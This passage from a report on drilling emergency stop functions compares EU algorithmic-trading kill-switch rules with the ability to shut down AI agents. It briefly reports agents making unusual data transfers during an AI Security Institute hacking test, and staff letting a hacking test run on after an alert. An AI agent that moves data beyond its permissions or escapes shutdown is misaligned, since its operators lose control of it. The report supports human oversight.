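Article 12 requires the firm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the exchanges it uses. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order, so that it can cancel some orders and leave others. *Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, explains that the firm may combine several switches and procedures, as long as a single decision can withdraw everything at once. The function does not apply to trades that have already gone through.

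Several other articles require the firm to check that this would work:

- Every year the firm assesses its own systems and controls, writes a report that senior management must approve, and corrects any deficiencies (Article 9).
- As part of that assessment, it tests whether its systems and controls, including the kill function, withstand twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The tests must not affect live trading (Article 10).
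- It reviews and tests its arrangements for disruptive incidents once a year, including those for shutting down an algorithm (Article 14).
- It periodically tests its communication channels, also outside trading hours, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in time (Article 16).
- It compares its own trading logs with records from exchanges, brokers and others (Article 17).

These requirements cover much of the invoice drill, including heavy load, absent staff and outside records. But a firm can meet them one at a time and so never discover that the alert, the phone call and the kill function all depend on the same network.

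Doubling the load may also be too mild a test. Suppose the control plane can handle ten commands a minute and has never received more than four. At double that load, eight a minute, an ordinary command takes 30 seconds on average, which looks acceptable. But an emergency may bring twelve a minute, more than the control plane can handle.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) is the best recent evidence on how firms apply the standard. The British regulator examined ten firms that trade with their own money. It found that self-assessments had improved since 2018 and that all ten firms had adequate controls for blocking faulty orders before they went out. But some firms had outdated policies, and some had left parts of RTS 6, such as the training of compliance staff, out of their assessments. Some had not recorded who was responsible for the controls or who was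 approved to operate a particular algorithm. Some firms' simulations did not seem to cover a wide range of market conditions.

The review does not mention the kill function, so it does not show whether these firms could have cancelled all their orders at once. A yearly self-assessment can also become mostly paperwork if nobody outside the firm checks it. The FCA obtained attestations (formal assurances) from two of the ten firms. It had sent no further data requests by the time it answered a freedom-of-information request in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

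For AI agents, the equivalents are mostly voluntary or still proposals. The October practices from NIST and its partner agencies include drills and independent external auditors, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, but are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. California's governor has asked experts for recommendations that include independent checks of emergency shutoffs, according to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each place where someone could halt it. That duty would cover the years after installation, when hidden faults build up.

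### How fast companies can cut off an agent

The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 prominent agents compiled from public information, found four that run autonomously but have no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the only documented options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. Undocumented controls may still exist, but a customer who can't find the instructions will struggle to plan a drill. Even if the documentation describes a stop button, the customer still has to find out what it stops.

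Surveys give some idea of how well companies think they could respond, although the firms that paid for these surveys sell controls for agents. In Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 900 senior technology leaders in the United States and Britain, only 6 per cent said they could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour, yet 58 per cent had already had to revoke an agent's access during a live incident. In Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), 32 per cent said they could detect and contain an agent's unauthorised action automatically within minutes, while 55 per cent needed hours and manual work. In a Salt Security survey, reported in Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* (2026), 17.5 per cent said they could interrupt agents automatically.

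The figures of 6 per cent within an hour and 32 per cent within minutes are hard to reconcile. Some companies may be able to block an agent's action without cancelling its access, and the surveys differed in their questions and respondents. The sponsors benefit from alarming results, but respondents may also overestimate their own controls. In Cequence's survey, 94 per cent were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33 per cent limited agents to the minimum. The surveys all show that most companies do not expect to stop an agent quickly, but a company has to time a drill to know its own speed.

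A prepared organisation can stop an agent within an hour. On 28 July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during a test of agents' hacking skills. It ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. But the institute was watching its own test and could end it without interrupting any customer's work.

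Drills should include agents that nobody uses any more. Cequence found that companies had indefinitely paused, discontinued or abandoned 31 per cent of their agent pilot projects, and that many of these projects left working credentials behind. SANS suggests picking a service account (an account that a program uses) at random and timing how long it takes to find out what the account has done in the past 90 days and what it can reach. A company could then try to cancel the account's access.

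### Whether to test on the live system

A live drill can cause the outage it is meant to prepare for, much as a routine capacity check disconnected Facebook's data centres in 2021. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 happened during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps. Operators had disabled some of the safety systems for the test. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, a flaw in the control rods briefly raised the reactor's power instead of lowering it. Engineers had observed this effect in 1983 while testing a similar reactor in Lithuania, but the designers had not corrected it. Chernobyl is a strong argument for keeping safety systems on during tests and for acting on what tests reveal.

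People who drill often may also come to assume that an alarm is only a drill. With a drill every month and a real emergency every ten years, 120 alarms out of 121 are drills. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar mistake in June 2026, when they let a hacking test continue after an alert. For the invoice agent, the company can make the assumption harmless by requiring staff to stop the agent at every alarm, with the controllers revealing only afterwards whether it was a drill.

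Less disruptive exercises avoid both problems but test less. Google uses role-playing sessions called the Wheel of Misfortune, and O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)* suggests basing such sessions on past incidents. These sessions let people practise decisions, but they can't reveal an expired key because they don't touch the live system. A separate copy of the system lets engineers apply extreme loads safely, which is presumably why RTS 6 keeps its load tests away from live trading. But the copy may have different credentials, network connections and staff.

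The earlier formula can help estimate how much live drills are worth. Suppose a company expects one emergency every ten years, and a failed stop would cost $10 million. If the stop develops 0.1 hidden failures a year, changing from yearly to monthly drills reduces its average probability of failure by about 0.046, which is worth about $46,000 a year. The 11 extra drills are worth running if each costs less than about $4,200, including staff time and the risk of an outage. A one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 million outage would account for $1,000 of that $4,200.

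Live drills are therefore easiest to justify when the company can limit what goes wrong. For the invoice agent, one-cent payments and a short delay make the risk small, and the company would learn whether its staff can use its keys. It could test heavy loads on a copy, then run a live drill on a quiet day, and later run one at the end of the month. Where even a brief halt could kill someone, staff have to make sure nobody is relying on the equipment before they test it. A hospital can test a ventilator's bedside stop between patients, and a grid operator can open one circuit breaker at a time after arranging another route for the electricity.
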